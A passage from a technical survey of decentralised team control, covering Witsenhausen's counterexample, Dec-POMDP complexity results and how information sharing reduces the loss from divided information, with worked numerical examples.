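In 2001, Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli represented the function by a neural network with one hidden layer. In the same year, Lee, Lau and Ho used a hierarchical search that first chose the number and position of the steps, then divided each step into smaller ones. Li, Marden and Shamma, in *Learning Approaches to the Witsenhausen Counterexample From a View of Potential Games*, divided the range of x₀ into 600 intervals and treated each interval as a player in a game with a common payoff. Each player chose a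 value of x₁ for its interval, and the choices settled after about 850 rounds. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, made no assumptions about the shape of the function. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014), in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, started with a highly random rule, and the steps appeared one after another as they gradually removed the randomness.

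The table gives the costs for k = 0.2 and σ = 5. Since C is zero, each cost is also the total shortfall. The last column gives the policy loss, which is each cost minus 0.16692, the lowest cost in the table for controllers with divided information. The true team optimum may be lower, so the actual policy losses could be larger than those shown.

| Policies | Expected cost | Policy loss, at least |
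|---|---|---|
| Controller 2 also sees x₀ | 0 | – |
| Controller 1 idle | 0.9615 | 0.795 |
| Best linear pair | 0.9600 | 0.793 |
| Witsenhausen's two levels, ±5 (1968) | 0.4043 | 0.237 |
| Best two levels | 0.3648 | 0.198 |
| Neural network (2001) | 0.1701 | 0.003 |
| Hierarchical search (2001) | 0.16731 | 0.0004 |
| Learning in a game (2009) | 0.16708 | 0.0002 |
| Iterative coding (2012) | 0.16692 | – |
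| Annealing (2014) | 0.16692 | – |

At least 83% of the best linear pair's shortfall is policy loss. The controllers could avoid this loss without any new observations, but neither could reduce it by changing only its own rule.

Some published figures differ from these. Li and colleagues list 0.961852 for the best linear pair, which cannot be the minimum because it is higher than the cost with controller 1 idle. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, give 0.1735 for the neural network, while Li and colleagues and Mehmetoglu and colleagues give 0.1701. Telsang and colleagues also estimated the cost of the best linear pair from 600,000 random samples and got 0.9587, which is below the exact minimum. That error is larger than the differences among the last four rows of the table, so ranking the best policies requires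 more accurate numerical integration.

The best policies found by different methods look much alike. In Li and colleagues' solution, controller 1 moves the state to one of seven levels, near 0, ±6.6, ±13.3 and ±20.3. For example, it moves any x₀ between about 3.3 and 10 to a value near 6.6. The steps slope slightly, and this one rises from 6.47 to 6.70. The levels are only about 6.6 apart, compared with 10 for Witsenhausen's two, so controller 2 makes more errors. In the hierarchical-search solution, these errors add 0.035 to the cost, and controller 1's effort adds the other 0.132. More levels barely help, because x₀ is rarely far enough from zero to reach them. When Mehmetoglu and colleagues went from three steps on each side of zero to five, the cost fell only from 0.166945 to 0.166923.

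Nobody has proved that these policies are close to optimal at the standard parameters, although the agreement between such different methods suggests that they are. Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, credits the lowest cost to an algorithm from 2017. Making small improvements to individual actions produced jagged policies, which the algorithm smoothed by also trying, at each observation, the actions chosen at nearby observations. Searching over a finite grid is also hard, because the discrete version of the problem is NP-complete, as *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (2019) recounts.

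### How much signalling can gain

At the standard parameters, the best linear pair has almost six times the cost of the best known policies. Mitter and Sahai proved in 1999 that this ratio can be made arbitrarily large by varying k and σ.

For example, suppose that k = 0.01 and σ = 100, so that kσ is still 1. The best linear pair has a cost of 0.9999. Suppose instead that controller 1 rounds the state to the nearest multiple of 10, and controller 2 rounds its reading in the same way. The rounding moves the state by an average squared distance of about 100/12, which adds only 0.0008 to the cost because k is so small. Controller 2 makes a mistake only if the noise exceeds five standard deviations, and these mistakes add about 0.00006. The total is about 0.0009, less than a thousandth of the linear cost. If σ grows further while kσ stays at 1, the linear cost approaches 1 and the cost of rounding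 approaches zero.

Grover, Park and Sahai later showed that relatively simple policies have costs within a constant factor of the optimum, whatever the values of k and σ. They compared the cost of these policies with a lower bound that applies to every policy. For Witsenhausen's original problem, *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) puts the ratio of the two at no more than 8, based on numerical calculations. This guarantee is loose for any one case, but it rules out the unlimited losses that linear policies can have.

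### Where linear policies are optimal

Witsenhausen showed that nonlinear policies win for some values of k and σ, but not for which ones. Lu and Li settled this in October 2026. Linear policies are optimal exactly when k is at least

k_c(σ) = (2 − q)√(1 − q²)

for σ > ½, where q is the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1

For σ ≤ ½, the threshold is zero and linear policies are always optimal, because there is too little uncertainty about the state for signaling to be worth the control effort it takes. For larger σ, the threshold rises with σ and approaches 2. Above the threshold, controller 1 keeps a fraction α of the state, where α solves k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²σ²)², and no other policies do as well.

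Lu and Li prove the threshold in two steps. They first find the condition under which controller 1 could gain by departing from a linear rule only for extremely large x₀. Under that condition, no linear rule is optimal. They then compare the distribution of x₁ under the best linear rule with every other possible distribution, and find a condition under which the linear rule is optimal. The two conditions give the same curve, so there is no undecided region between them.

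For σ = 5, q is about 0.0194 and the threshold is about 1.98. The standard value of k = 0.2 is about a tenth of that, far inside the nonlinear region. The cost weights effort by k², so this weight would have to be about 98 times as large before a linear pair became optimal.

Most of the benefit from nonlinear rules disappears well before the threshold. *Deterministic Annealing Optimization for Witsenhausen's and Related Decentralized Stochastic Control Problems* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2016) reports a nonlinear policy with a cost of 0.844 at k = 0.63 and σ = 5, compared with 0.961 for the best linear pair. Lu and Li searched 106 combinations of k and σ below the threshold and found an improvement on the best linear pair in only 39. They note that such searches can miss gains that occur only for rare values of x₀. At k = 1 and σ = 1, for example, the threshold is about 1.57, so the optimal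 rule is nonlinear. Telsang and colleagues took this case to be in the linear region, and their numerical solution had almost the same cost as the best linear pair, 0.4185. A designer who used linear rules there would probably lose very little.

Lu and Li also show that below the threshold no "tame" function is exactly optimal for controller 1. Tameness, a concept from mathematical logic, roughly covers functions whose formulas cannot produce endless oscillation, including polynomials, exponentials and anything built from a finite number of such pieces. If a tame function grows no faster than a straight line, the ratio f(x)/x must approach a limit as x grows. For the optimal rule, the ratio x₁/x₀ instead keeps moving between two different limits, over ever larger ranges of x₀.

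This rules out any neural network with a finite number of standard units, such as rectified linear or sigmoid units, as an exact solution, because such a network computes a tame function. Lu and Li do not claim that tame functions must have a noticeably higher cost, and Mehmetoglu and colleagues cite a proof by Wu and Verdú that functions made of straight pieces can come as close to the minimum cost as desired. The endless oscillation happens at values of x₀ so large that they almost never occur. The 2001 neural network, which had a single hidden layer, was already within 2% of the best known cost.

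### Longer chains

In November 2026, Zhu and Başar extended the problem to a chain of any number of controllers. Controller 1 again sees x₀ exactly. Each later controller sees only a noisy reading of the state its predecessor left, and receives no earlier readings. A controller in the middle of the chain therefore has to interpret one signal and produce another with the same action. If each controller also had all its predecessors' observations, the cost would again be zero, because the others could leave all the control to the last controller, whose action adds nothing to the cost.

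Zhu and Başar require every controller except the last to use a linear rule. The state then stays Gaussian, so the rest of the chain depends on it only through its variance. This lets them find the best linear rules by working backwards from the end of the chain, one variance at a time.

With three controllers, k = 0.2 for each of the first two, σ = 5 and noise of variance 1 in both readings, their numerical search found three separate local minima:

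| Arrangement | Controller 1 removes | Controller 2 removes | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 49% of the state | 75% of its reading | 0.901 |
| Cancel | 95% of the state | 5% of its reading | 0.958 |
| Defer | 5% of the state | 5% of its reading | 0.958 |

The relay is the only arrangement in which both controllers do a substantial part of the work. Its cost is 6.3% lower than when everything is left to controller 3. But a team that has settled on cancelling or deferring cannot reach the relay through small improvements, because every small change to the two rules raises the cost, even if both change together.

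The relay is best only when the variance of x₀ is between about 21.9 and 28.2. Below that range cancelling is best, and above it deferring is best. The best rules change abruptly at these limits. A penalty on the size of the state after controller 1 has acted, only about 1% as large as the penalty on the final state, is also enough to stop the relay from being best. Rules tuned for one set of conditions may therefore be the wrong kind after a modest change in those conditions.

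None of the three is close to the team optimum. Controller 2 could stay idle while controllers 1 and 3 used the best known policies for Witsenhausen's original problem, since controller 3 would then see the same noisy reading as before. The cost would then be 0.167, less than a fifth of the relay's. Zhu and Başar also prove that linear signalling becomes worthless in a chain of any fixed length as the variance of x₀ grows, because the cost of the best linear rules approaches that of leaving all the work to the last controller.

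### Components in sequence

Many systems are laid out like these chains, with each component working on the previous one's output. The simplest way to avoid Witsenhausen's difficulty is to pass on the earlier components' inputs along with their outputs. If each component also knows the rules that the earlier ones follow, the information structure becomes partially nested.

Tests of such a change can easily overstate its benefit. In Witsenhausen's problem, giving x₀ to controller 2 lowers the cost of a pair of linear rules from 0.96 to zero. But better rules could have achieved at least 0.793 of that reduction with the original observations, so the information itself is worth at most 0.167, not the 0.96 an engineer would measure.

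Controller 1's action is useful only because of what controller 2 does next, so its training score has to include the final result. If the score counted only controller 1's own effort, controller 1 would learn to do nothing, and the team's cost would be at least 0.9615. If the score rewarded controller 1 for leaving a small state behind, training would not favor pushing the state from 2 to 5.

Signalling also makes components harder to replace one at a time. Suppose controller 1 uses Witsenhausen's two levels, but an engineer replaces controller 2 with one that multiplies its reading by 25/26, a rule designed for an idle partner. The cost rises from 0.404 to 1.37, which is higher than if neither controller were designed to signal. In the opposite mismatch, where controller 1 is idle but controller 2 still treats every reading as a noisy 5 or −5, the cost is about 10. Either component might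 pass a test with the partner it was designed for, and the failure would appear only when mismatched components were combined.

The size of these effects depends on the noise between the components. If controller 2 could read x₁ exactly, it could remove the state without help, and the cost would be zero. Software components often read one another's outputs exactly, but they face a comparable difficulty when an output leaves out something a later component needs, as a short summary or a single score can.

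## Decisions over time: why the best divided policy is hard to compute

Witsenhausen's two controllers act once each, but most teams of robots or software agents act many times, and each action can change both the state of the world and what the agents observe next. The usual model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and actions.

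### The model and its policies

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) defines a two-agent Dec-POMDP by the elements in the table. The last column applies them to the earlier repair problem, in which two agents with unreliable alarms must act together to remove a fault. The agents now have several rounds to do so.

| Element | Meaning | In the repair problem |
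|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | Fault, no fault |
| A₁, A₂ | Actions open to each agent | Act, wait |
| P | Probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | A fault disappears if both agents act and otherwise stays; no new faults arise |
| R | Common reward, given the state, both actions and the next state | −1 for each agent that acts, −4 if a fault remains |
| Ω₁, Ω₂ | Observations each agent can receive | Alarm, quiet |
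| O | Probability of each pair of observations | Each alarm is right 90% of the time, independently |
| T | Horizon | Number of rounds |

The system starts with a fault half the time, and each agent gets a new reading before every decision. The agents don't see the costs or each other's actions, so they never learn directly whether a repair worked.

A *local policy* specifies an agent's action for every history, meaning every sequence of observations the agent might have received so far. A *joint policy* consists of one local policy for each agent. In the repair problem, an agent can have 2 histories when it first acts, 4 in the second round and 8 in the third, and its policy specifies one of two actions for each.

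| Rounds | Histories per agent | Local policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 14 | 16,384 | 268 million |
| 4 | 30 | 1.07 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 62 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10³⁷ |

A computer that checked a billion joint policies per second would need more than 36 years for four rounds and far longer than the age of the universe for five.

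A central controller has even more policies than the team, so the number of policies alone does not make the problem hard. Over two rounds, the controller can receive 20 different histories of paired readings and has four joint actions for each, which gives about 1.1 trillion policies, compared with the team's 4,096. But it can reduce its whole history to one number, the probability that there is a fault, and then work backwards from the last round to find the best action for each probability separately. The agents in a team cannot simplify their problem this way.

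### Why the state is not enough

With two rounds, the repair problem is small enough to solve by hand. A central controller should send both agents in the first round if at least one alarm sounds, because a fault left in place costs 4 per round. If neither alarm sounds, it should wait, and acting later gains nothing. The expected cost is C = 1.22.

The team's best policy is for each agent to act if its first alarm sounds and to ignore its second. The first round then costs 1.38 on average, as in the one-round problem, and the remaining faults add 0.38 in the second round. The team optimum is T = 1.76, and the information loss is 0.54, three times the 0.18 in the one-round problem.

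If both agents instead act at every alarm, the cost is 1.80. Neither agent can lower this cost by changing only its own policy, because it is worth responding to second alarms if the partner does too, and best to ignore them otherwise. An agent's best action therefore depends on its partner's policy as well as on the probability of a fault.

It also has to consider what its partner has observed. Suppose that both agents act on a first alarm, and that agent 2 acts in the second round only if its alarm has sounded both times. Agent 1 might then have either of these histories:

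- Its alarm sounded in both rounds. The chance that a fault remains is 47%. But a remaining fault would mean that agent 2 didn't act in the first round, so its first alarm was silent and it will not act now. Agent 1 should wait.
- Its alarm sounded only in the second round. The chance of a fault is 50%, and if there is one, agent 2's first alarm probably sounded. Acting costs 1 and saves 1.62 on average, so agent 1 should act.

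The probability of a fault is almost the same in both cases, but agent 1's best action differs because agent 2 is likely to have a different history.

If agent 2's policy is fixed, agent 1 faces an ordinary one-agent problem in which the unknowns are the state and agent 2's history. The number of possible histories doubles with each round. But the designer has to choose both policies, and changing what one agent does after one history can change the other agent's best action after many of its own histories.

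### How hard the general problem is

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions, so Bernstein and colleagues ask whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected reward of at least K. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question.

They require the horizon T to be smaller than the number of states. The table shows how the difficulty then depends on what each agent sees.

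| Who decides and what they observe | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | P-complete |
| One agent with partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with partial observations | NEXP-complete |
| Two or more agents whose combined observations reveal the state | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time that grows polynomially with the length of the problem's description. PSPACE allows any amount of time but only a polynomial amount of memory.

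NEXP extends NP, the class of problems where every yes answer has a proof, called a certificate, that can be checked in polynomial time. In NEXP, the check can take exponential time, so the certificate can be exponentially long. For a Dec-POMDP, the certificate is a sufficiently good joint policy written out in full. With 30 rounds of the repair problem, each agent's part of that policy would have about 2.1 billion entries. A problem is complete for NEXP if it is in NEXP and every other problem in NEXP can be translated into it efficiently.

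Complexity theorists have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. This result does not depend on an unproved conjecture, unlike the usual argument that NP-complete problems are intractable. If NEXP also differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

The limit on the horizon is needed only to show that the problem is in NEXP. A horizon of a million takes seven digits to write, but a policy for that many rounds could be too long even for a certificate of exponential length. Without the limit, the problem is still at least as hard as every problem in NEXP.

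The last row of the table isolates the effect of dividing control. If the agents' combined observations reveal the state, a central controller that sees them all faces the easiest problem in the table, while the team faces one of the hardest. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman had proved the team's problem this hard only for three or more agents in a 2000 conference paper with the same title. The 2002 version extended the proof to two.

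With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that this is true even of a single agent with partial observations, so divided control is not the cause. Bernstein and colleagues extend the result to teams that jointly observe the state by adding a second agent that sees everything but can't affect anything.

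### The tiling proof

The hardness proof starts from a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. Given a set of tile types and rules about which types can be neighbours, the task is to decide whether tiles can fill an n-by-n grid without breaking a rule, with a specified type, t₀, in the corner. The puzzle gives n in binary, so ten or eleven digits can specify a grid of about a million squares.

The 2000 paper turns any such puzzle into a Dec-POMDP:

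1. The environment picks two squares at random, one binary digit at a time. It shows the first square's position to agent 1 and the second's to agent 2.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its own square.
3. The reward is −1 if the answers are inconsistent with a valid tiling, and 0 otherwise. Agents asked about the same square must give the same type, agents asked about neighbouring squares must give types that can be neighbours, and agent 1 must answer t₀ if its square is the corner.

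Neither agent knows which square the other has, so each needs an answer ready for every square, which makes its policy a complete tiling. The agents are certain to avoid the penalty only if their tilings are identical and valid, so the best expected reward is zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The Dec-POMDP stays small because its state stores only the latest digit, a count of the digits so far, and enough information to determine whether the two squares are equal, adjacent or in the corner. It doesn't store the positions themselves. Choosing both positions on a grid of a million squares takes only 40 steps.

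A central controller that saw both squares could usually avoid the penalty without solving the puzzle, since it would need only a compatible pair of tiles for those two squares. Police question two suspects separately for a similar reason, because suspects questioned together could make their answers match without having worked out a full story.

The construction must be more elaborate for two agents whose combined observations reveal the state, because no part of the state can be hidden from both. After naming their tiles, the agents have to repeat their positions digit by digit. The process checks one digit from each agent, and only the other agent knows which digit that is. An agent that misreports its position therefore risks a penalty. The process computes whether the squares are neighbours only during this stage, when it is too late for the agents to change their tiles.

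Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, examined whether accepting an approximate answer would make the problem easier. They modelled the agents as provers in an interactive protocol, where a checker questions several parties separately, and found complexity bounds that approximation does not lower. According to Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, the result shows that even approximating the best policy remains in NEXP when the agents jointly observe the state.

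### A single decision can already be hard

Some of the difficulty arises even when each agent decides only once. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1982), in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, studied two agents that each make one observation and one decision. A table lists the acceptable pairs of decisions for each pair of observations, and the problem is to determine whether the agents can always reach an acceptable pair without communicating. An algorithm can solve it in polynomial time if each agent has two options, but it is NP-complete if one of them has three.

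*On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) showed that the problem is also NP-complete for three agents with two options each. With two agents, each row of the table restricts two yes-or-no choices, which gives an easy kind of logic puzzle. With a third agent, each row restricts three choices, and the general puzzle of that kind is NP-complete. A central controller could look up an acceptable combination in the table, so the difficulty comes entirely from dividing the information.

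Minimising errors is also hard for two agents with two options each if some errors are unavoidable. Tsitsiklis and Athans consider two sensors that each send one bit to a centre, which declares a detection only if both bits are 1. Choosing the best rules for the sensors is NP-complete, even when someone who saw both readings would never make a mistake.

The detection problem becomes easy if the two readings are independent given the true state. Each sensor then needs only a threshold on how strongly its reading favours a detection. With 20 possible readings per sensor, this leaves 441 pairs of rules to compare instead of about 1.1 trillion.

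These results concern finite lists of observations and actions. In *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) argue that the general team problem remains hard when it is continuous, although continuous problems can be easier than their discrete versions, as linear programming is easier than integer programming. If P differs from NP and some related conjectures hold, no algorithm can solve the continuous team problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. The same paper contains the original proof that the discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete.

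### Easier classes

Goldman and Zilberstein looked for conditions that make decisions over time easier. In their main example, two robots try to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but can't see the other, and a robot that tries to move sometimes stays where it is.

This problem has three helpful properties. Neither robot's movements affect the other's (*independent transitions*), neither robot's position or actions affect what the other observes (*independent observations*), and their combined observations reveal the state. The robots interact only through their common objective.

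Goldman and Zilberstein prove that the problem is then NP-complete. Each robot needs to know only its current square and the time, because its past route reveals nothing about where the other robot is. On a 10-by-10 grid with 20 steps, a local policy has 2,000 entries, one for each square and time, instead of one for every possible route. There are still far too many policies to try them all, but a computer can check any one quickly.

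If there is only one place to meet and every move costs the same, the problem becomes P-complete. Each robot can plan its own cheapest route and ignore the other. With several possible meeting places, the same method works for each place in turn, provided that neither robot would ever gain by switching to another on the way.

Having a goal does not make the best policy easier to compute unless the independence conditions hold. They fail if the robots can push the same obstacle, because one robot's actions then affect where the other ends up. They also fail if one robot carries a torch, because its actions then affect what the other can see.

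Allen and Zilberstein (2009), in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, show how quickly the advantage disappears. They consider teams whose reward separates into one part for each agent, but whose agents can still affect each other in one of these ways:

- One agent's action can change the result of another's, as when a task can't succeed until someone else has finished an earlier one. This is NEXP-complete in general, but it is in NP if the number of such dependencies grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states.
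- One agent can change which actions are available to another. In their example, two people act independently except that they share a rowboat, and whoever crosses the river first leaves the other without it. This class is also NEXP-complete.

Planetary rovers working at separate sites come close to the easier class, as do factory robots that seldom affect each other's work. If the rovers share a charger, they are in the same position as the people with the rowboat. The SustainDC data centre falls outside the easier class because the scheduler's jobs heat the room that the cooling agent controls. The centre's battery comes closer because its charge depends on the battery agent's own actions and no agent's actions affect the carbon intensity of the grid.

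A particular system may be manageable to plan for even if it belongs to a hard class. Allen and Zilberstein stress that their results describe the worst case, and that specialised methods have solved interesting examples from the same classes in reasonable time.

### What planning algorithms do

An exact planner has to avoid examining most policies. In the two-round repair problem, any joint policy in which an agent doesn't act on its first alarm leaves at least 90% of faults in place after the first round. Its cost is therefore at least 1.8, which is more than the best policy's 1.76. Once a planner has found the best policy, it can discard 3,072 of the 4,096 joint policies without considering what they do in the second round. It can also merge histories that carry the same information. For example, if neither agent acts in the first round, an agent learns the same thing from an alarm followed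 by silence as from silence followed by an alarm.

Another exact approach, *dynamic programming*, builds policies backwards from the last step. Goldman and Zilberstein credit Hansen and colleagues with extending it to general Dec-POMDPs in 2004. They also describe an exact algorithm by Becker and colleagues for teams with independent transitions and observations.

A later method treats the team as one planner that chooses the agents' rules round by round. The planner tracks an *occupancy state* instead of the true state. The occupancy state gives the probability of every combination of world state and agents' histories under the rules chosen so far. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classifies this conversion as an exact reduction, meaning that the converted problem has the same optimal value and the same solutions.

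The problem remains hard after this reduction. In the fifth round of the repair problem, the occupancy state has at most 2,048 entries, which is easy to store. But each agent has 32 possible histories by then, so the planner must choose among about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of rules for that round alone. Garrido-Merchán also notes that updating the occupancy state requires the probabilities of all transitions and observations. The method therefore suits planning with a known model, but agents that learn by trial and error can't use it directly.

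Approximate planners are not guaranteed to find the best policy. A method that Nair and colleagues published in 2003 searches for a person-by-person optimum. In the two-round repair problem, such a search stops immediately, at a cost of 4, if both agents start by always waiting. If both start by acting at every alarm, it stops at a cost of 1.80, close to the team optimum of 1.76. The search gives no indication of how close either result is to the team optimum.

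### Hard problems with small losses, and easy ones with large losses

All these complexity results concern the worst-case computation needed to find the best divided policy. They do not indicate the size of the information loss, T − C.

The tiling problem is hard to solve, but its information loss is tiny. If both agents always answer t₀, they can be penalised only when their squares are neighbours, which happens with probability less than 2/n². On a grid with 1,024 squares on each side, their expected cost is therefore below 0.000002. The information loss can't be larger than this, since C is at least zero. Determining whether a better pair of policies would reduce the cost to exactly zero is NEXP-complete, but hardly any designer would care about the difference. The hardness of approximation must therefore come from other problems, where the difference between good and bad policies is larger.

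For an easy problem with a large loss, suppose agent 1 sees a random four-digit code and agent 2 has to enter it. Agent 1 cannot send a message, and a wrong entry costs 1. A central controller would enter the correct code, so C = 0. Agent 2 can only guess, and every guess is equally good, so T = 0.9999. The best policy takes no computation to find, but the team loses almost everything a central controller could achieve.

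Computational hardness affects performance through the policy loss. A designer who can't find the best joint policy may settle for a worse one, and can't say how much worse it is without knowing T. Designers can still put an upper limit on the information loss if they can calculate C and A, the cost of the policies in use, because A − C includes both losses. In the two-round repair problem, A − C is 0.58 for agents that act at every alarm, so the information loss can't exceed 0.58. Its actual value is 0.54. The limit is easiest to calculate when the agents' combined observations reveal the state, because C is then relatively easy to compute.

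## When the loss is small: communication, weak coupling and many components

Information loss occurs only when one agent knows something that should change what another does. It therefore shrinks if the agents share what they know, if the information each one needs is available locally, or if there are so many agents that their individual surprises average out.

### Free and instant sharing

Suppose every agent receives all the others' observations before it acts, and sending them doesn't reduce the payoff. Each agent can then work out what a central controller would do and carry out its own part, so T = C and the information loss is zero. The agents only have to agree in advance how to break ties between equally good joint actions. In the problem where one agent sees a four-digit code and the other must enter it, one message containing the code lowers the loss from 0.9999 to zero.

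Agents that share everything can still have a large policy loss, because finding the best policy remains PSPACE-hard when their pooled observations reveal only part of the state.

### Sharing late or in part

Real communication channels are often slow or limited. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a general method for finding the best policies in such cases. The method separates the *common information*, which all the agents know, from what each agent knows privately.

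The method introduces a fictitious coordinator that sees only the common information. The coordinator gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to every private observation the agent might have. The agent then takes the action assigned to its actual observation. The coordinator chooses prescriptions rather than actions because the best action depends on private observations it does not have.

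The coordinator has only the common information, which every agent also has, so each agent can work out its own prescription without being told. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every set of team policies corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa. The team's problem therefore becomes a problem for one decision maker whose actions are prescriptions.

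Their simplest example has two controllers that each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose a bit. Each controller has 16 possible rules, which makes 256 pairs of rules. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately. For each value, each controller has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs, so the coordinator has to evaluate only 32 pairs in total.

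In a problem with many steps, the coordinator keeps track of the probability of each combination of state and private information, given the common information. It then works backwards from the last step. For example, suppose the agents in the two-round repair problem exchange their first readings after the first round. In the first round, both should act if their own alarm sounds. The coordinator's second prescription depends on the readings they then exchange:

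- If both alarms sounded, both agents acted and no fault remains, so both should wait.
- If neither sounded, the chance of a fault is only 1.2%, so both should wait.
- If only one sounded, one agent acted alone and achieved nothing. The chance of a fault is 50%, as it was at the start, so each agent should act if its new alarm sounds.

Sharing reports one round late lowers the expected cost from 1.76 to 1.65, compared with 1.22 for a central controller. The information loss therefore falls from 0.54 to 0.43, a reduction of only about a fifth. The coordinator also makes the solution much easier to find, because it needs to evaluate only 1,024 pairs of prescriptions for the second round and 16 for the first, rather than the agents' roughly one million joint policies.

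This advantage disappears as the delay grows, because each prescription has to cover more private readings. For each belief it might hold, the repair agents' coordinator has to compare 16 pairs of prescriptions at each step with a delay of one round, 256 with two and 65,536 with three. With five, the number is 1.8 × 10¹⁹, the same as in the fifth round for agents that never share.

The method also covers agents that pool their histories at regular intervals, or that share their actions but not their observations. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) traces variants of it to earlier work on special cases, including partially nested systems with a common past. Improving one agent's policy at a time would not lead to the same result. If agent 2's policy depends on every detail of the shared history, agent 1 may need those details to predict what agent 2 will do, so the agents can replace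 the history with a summary only if they all switch together.

### Learning what to share

The coordinator takes the sharing arrangement as given. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) lets the agents also decide which past observations and actions to share. The agents maximise their reward minus a penalty for each item shared. "Quasi-classical" is another name for partially nested.

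Liu and colleagues assume throughout that the agents' joint observations are informative about the state, meaning that if two beliefs about the state differ, their predictions of those observations differ by at least a fixed proportion of that difference. This assumption alone does not make the problem tractable, so they add four conditions and prove that dropping any one of them makes it hard again.

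| Condition | What can go wrong without it | Complexity without it |
|---|---|---|
| The information structure is quasi-classical before any extra sharing | Costly communication may leave the agents with a structure in which they don't know what influenced them | PSPACE-hard |
| Agents decide what to share using only common information | The choice of what to share can itself become a signal about private information | NP-hard |
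| Agents do not share or reuse actions that have no effect on the state | Sharing such an action can make its author's policy matter to others when it didn't before | NP-hard |
| The other agents' observations can distinguish any two beliefs about the state | An agent may affect the state in ways the others cannot detect | PSPACE-hard |

The second condition still lets agents share private observations. For instance, an agent may follow the rule "send the latest reading every third step", but not the rule "send the reading if it is high".

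The coordinator still has to choose the best prescriptions at each step, which is itself a team problem and can be NP-hard. Liu and colleagues therefore also assume that these one-step problems can be solved in polynomial time. For several specific sharing arrangements, their planning algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time and comes within any fixed distance of the best achievable result. Quasi-polynomial functions, such as n^(log n), can grow faster than any polynomial but grow much more slowly than an exponential. If the agents don't know the model, a learning version gives the same guarantee with high probability, using a quasi-polynomial number of samples.

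The guarantee limits the policy loss but not the information loss, because it compares the learned policies only with the best ones that meet the conditions. If sending messages carries a large penalty, the best policy may be to send very few, and the agents will still perform much worse than a central controller.

*Towards Principled AI Agents with Decentralized and Asymmetric Information* (Liu, 2026) takes a similar approach to games, where agents may have different objectives. It also uses complexity results to justify its assumptions about information sharing and observability, and it compresses the common information, which makes planning faster.

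Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm on two small benchmarks, with 20 random seeds for each setting. The agents always received each other's information one step late, but could get more of it sooner by accepting a penalty. In Dectiger, where two agents listen for a tiger before choosing a door, more sharing raised the average reward over ten steps, from 3.31 with no extra sharing to 3.87 with full sharing.

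The results for Grid3x3, a meeting problem on a three-by-three grid, were less orderly:

| Steps | No extra sharing | Sharing at a cost of 0.01 per item (reward before cost) | Full sharing, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 0.15 |

Agents can ignore extra information, so the best achievable reward with full sharing over ten steps is at least about 1.25. The learned policies fell short of that optimum by at least 1.10, and the whole shortfall is policy loss.

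### Influence that fades with distance

Agents may not need information from the whole system if distant events hardly affect their best actions. Consider a long row of rooms, each with its own heating controller. Controller i has a target xᵢ for its setting uᵢ, and differences between neighbouring rooms are also costly:

Σᵢ (uᵢ − xᵢ)² + Σᵢ (uᵢ − uᵢ₊₁)²

The targets are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Every room is indirectly coupled to every other, so a central controller uses all the targets. But the weight it gives to a target d rooms away is 0.447 × 0.382^d, which is 0.17 for a neighbour and 0.025 for a room three rooms away. Away from the ends of the row, the centralised optimum is 0.553 per room.

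Now suppose each controller sees only its own target and those of the nearest rooms on each side. It could use the best team rule for that information, or use the central controller's rule and leave out the targets it can't see.

| Rooms seen on each side | Information loss per room | Total shortfall with the shortened central rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1139 | 0.1528 |
| 1 | 0.0186 | 0.0223 |
| 2 | 0.0028 | 0.0033 |
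| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

Each additional room on either side reduces the information loss by a factor of six or seven. The shortened central rule does slightly worse than the best team rule, and the difference is policy loss.

Shin, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Distributed Linear-Quadratic Regulator for Networked Systems*, prove a general result of this kind for systems that change over time. Their agents sit at the nodes of a network, with linear dynamics that link neighbours and a quadratic cost. Each agent uses the central controller's rule but ignores every state more than κ steps away in the network. If x̄ is the starting state of the whole system, the total shortfall satisfies

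A − C ≤ Γδ^κ‖x̄‖²

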